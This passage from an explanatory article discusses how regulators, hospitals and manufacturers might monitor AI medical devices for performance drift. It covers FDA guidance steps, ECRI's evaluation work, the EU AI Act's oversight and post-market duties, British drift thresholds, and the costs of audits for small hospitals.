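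Many of the errors would not qualify for a report anyway. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event, acknowledging that the reporting system leaves them out. As with the crash reports on automated driving, a count of events doesn't give a failure rate.

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, is trying to collect a wider range of reports. It asks hospitals and clinicians to report any incident where an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk, even if nobody was hurt. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them. This approach should bring in more near misses, but someone still has to suspect the AI before reporting an incident.

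### What the FDA has done since its 2025 request

In autumn 2025, the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the agency was especially interested in ways to detect, assess and limit changes in performance over time. The deadline for comments was 1 December, and MedTech Dive reports that the FDA received more than 100.

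The FDA has since taken several steps, but none yet makes monitoring a general duty. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content, and asked about monitoring after release. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

On 1 October, the FDA published its priorities for the next year. They include finishing its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been a draft since January 2025, and writing a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, describes monitoring plans that would cover both changes in performance and possible causes, such as a shift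 in the inputs. Guidance that included such plans would go further than the PCCP guidance, but it still would not be binding.

The FDA can require monitoring for particular kinds of device. When it authorises a new type, it can attach conditions called special controls. FDA slides on generative AI give a performance monitoring plan as an example.

ECRI (2026) announced the most practical step so far on 3 December, a contract for it to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, and that Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or list of participants. If many hospitals measure the same device in the same way, they could show that it works well in some places and badly in others, which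 is hard to learn from one hospital's records or a national count of accidents. But results will take some time.

### The European Union's AI Act

European law combines human review with monitoring. Rotalinti and colleagues expect most AI medical devices to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act places duties on both the companies that supply high-risk systems and the organisations that use them.

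Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to a written plan. Unlike under the American approach, a supplier can't avoid this duty by deciding not to propose any changes.

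Oversight under Article 14 can correct wrong flags, while monitoring under Article 72 could also reveal patients the model never flagged, if the hospital shared patient outcomes with the supplier.

Article 14 also concerns what people are able to do, and it is easier to give them those abilities than to ensure they make good decisions. Schabacker made a similar point about X-rays. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but it won't know how often a quick look catches a serious error unless it audits the reviewers.

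The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. In April 2026, Rotalinti and colleagues gave August 2027 as the date of the final stage, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties for products such as medical devices until August 2028. Manufacturers preparing for Articles 14 and 72 therefore have to track changes to the deadlines.

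### When a British regulator might act on drift

A duty to monitor is of little use unless someone decides how large a change must be before the company acts. The British expert group proposes judging a change by its speed, size, cause and impact. Its paper gives the consensus of regulators, clinicians, data scientists and industry representatives, and is not legally binding.

The group suggests setting at least two thresholds in advance, one for a warning and a more severe one for action. The measure could be the AUROC, the calibration error or the number of patients who would receive different care. The invented hospital, where sensitivity starts at 80%, might set the warning threshold at 75% and the action threshold at 70%. The broken laboratory feed, which lowers sensitivity to 60%, would cross both at once.

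The response depends on how quickly and how far performance declines. A sudden, large decline in a tool used to decide which patients to see first might justify suspending it and telling the authorities. A slow, small decline in a screening tool might need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next routine update. The group would also examine an unexpected improvement, because it also means the device no longer behaves as it did when the regulator assessed it.

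Drift can have a legal impact as well as a clinical one. A shift that makes a model less accurate for one ethnic group could break British equality or data protection law, even if its average accuracy hardly changes. A manufacturer that tracks only overall performance could therefore stay within its safety thresholds and still have a legal problem.

The group gives no universal numerical limits. That is sensible, because a missed stroke matters more than an unnecessary repeat scan. But it leaves manufacturers to propose limits for their own products, and a company that wants to avoid trouble has a reason to propose loose ones. A regulator would have to compare the limits of similar devices to notice that one company's were too loose.

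### The case for firmer duties, and the case against

Patients who answered the FDA's request wanted stronger reporting after release, MedTech Dive reports. Fang and colleagues ask policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) supports continuous monitoring and wants hospitals to pool their data for analysis (*Washington Download*, 2025).

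The main argument for legally requiring companies to monitor their medical AI is that a decline in a model's performance is hard to see from outside the company. If neither of two companies publishes its monitoring results, a hospital can't easily choose the better-monitored product, so a company gains little by spending money on monitoring. A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage to companies that do, because their competitors would have to monitor too.

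Device makers reply that they already have such duties. They must run a quality system, and RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that they want the FDA to rely on it instead of creating a new framework. Their argument is reasonable for faults that customers report, but weaker for unnoticed faults, which produce no complaints to investigate.

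The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment if they are too strict or too loose. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that regulating products throughout their life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market. A start-up with one product has to bear the full cost of a monitoring team, which a large company can spread over many products.

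Hospitals face the same problem of scale. The American Hospital Association sent its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the association wants oversight to focus on higher-risk devices, and that it pointed out that rural hospitals and those serving many poor patients lack resources.

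Audits cost small hospitals more per patient. The invented hospital spent about $16,000 on reading 800 unflagged records. An annual audit of that size would cost about 30 cents for each of the 52,000 patients it scores a year. A hospital that scores 50 patients a week would need just as many records for an equally reliable answer, so it would pay about $6 per patient. It would also need 18 weeks to collect 800 unflagged records.

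Twenty small hospitals could share the work by reading 40 records each. Together they could detect a faulty update that affected them all, at a cost of $800 per hospital. But if the laboratory feed had broken at only one of them, the expected number of missed patients in the combined sample would rise only from 8.9 to 9.3, and the audit would almost certainly not detect the fault. Each hospital would still need to check its own data feed, which costs much less because it requires no expert readers.

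The Paragon Health Institute, a policy research group, proposes a compromise that would apply only to devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could harm patients. Companies would periodically retest these devices on existing test data, and registries would combine performance data from many health systems. Retesting on old data would catch a model whose answers had changed, which is a real risk with generative AI. It would miss a change in the patients or a broken data feed, because the old records contain neither. The registries would have to detect these problems, and to find a fault at one hospital, they would need to examine each hospital's results separately.

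Medical groups want manufacturers to be responsible for reporting, according to MedTech Dive. This would spare small hospitals the analysis, but not all of the cost. Manufacturers know their models and can compare hospitals, but they need hospitals to tell them patients' outcomes and when a laboratory has changed a code. If the duty fell on manufacturers alone, they would lack this data unless hospitals agreed to supply it and somebody paid to collect it.

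Whatever the law requires, a hospital has to decide who can switch a device off. Schabacker urged buyers to decide this before they introduce a device, and to decide who may suspend it across a whole unit and who judges whether it is safe to use again. A small hospital can make these decisions without hiring a data scientist.
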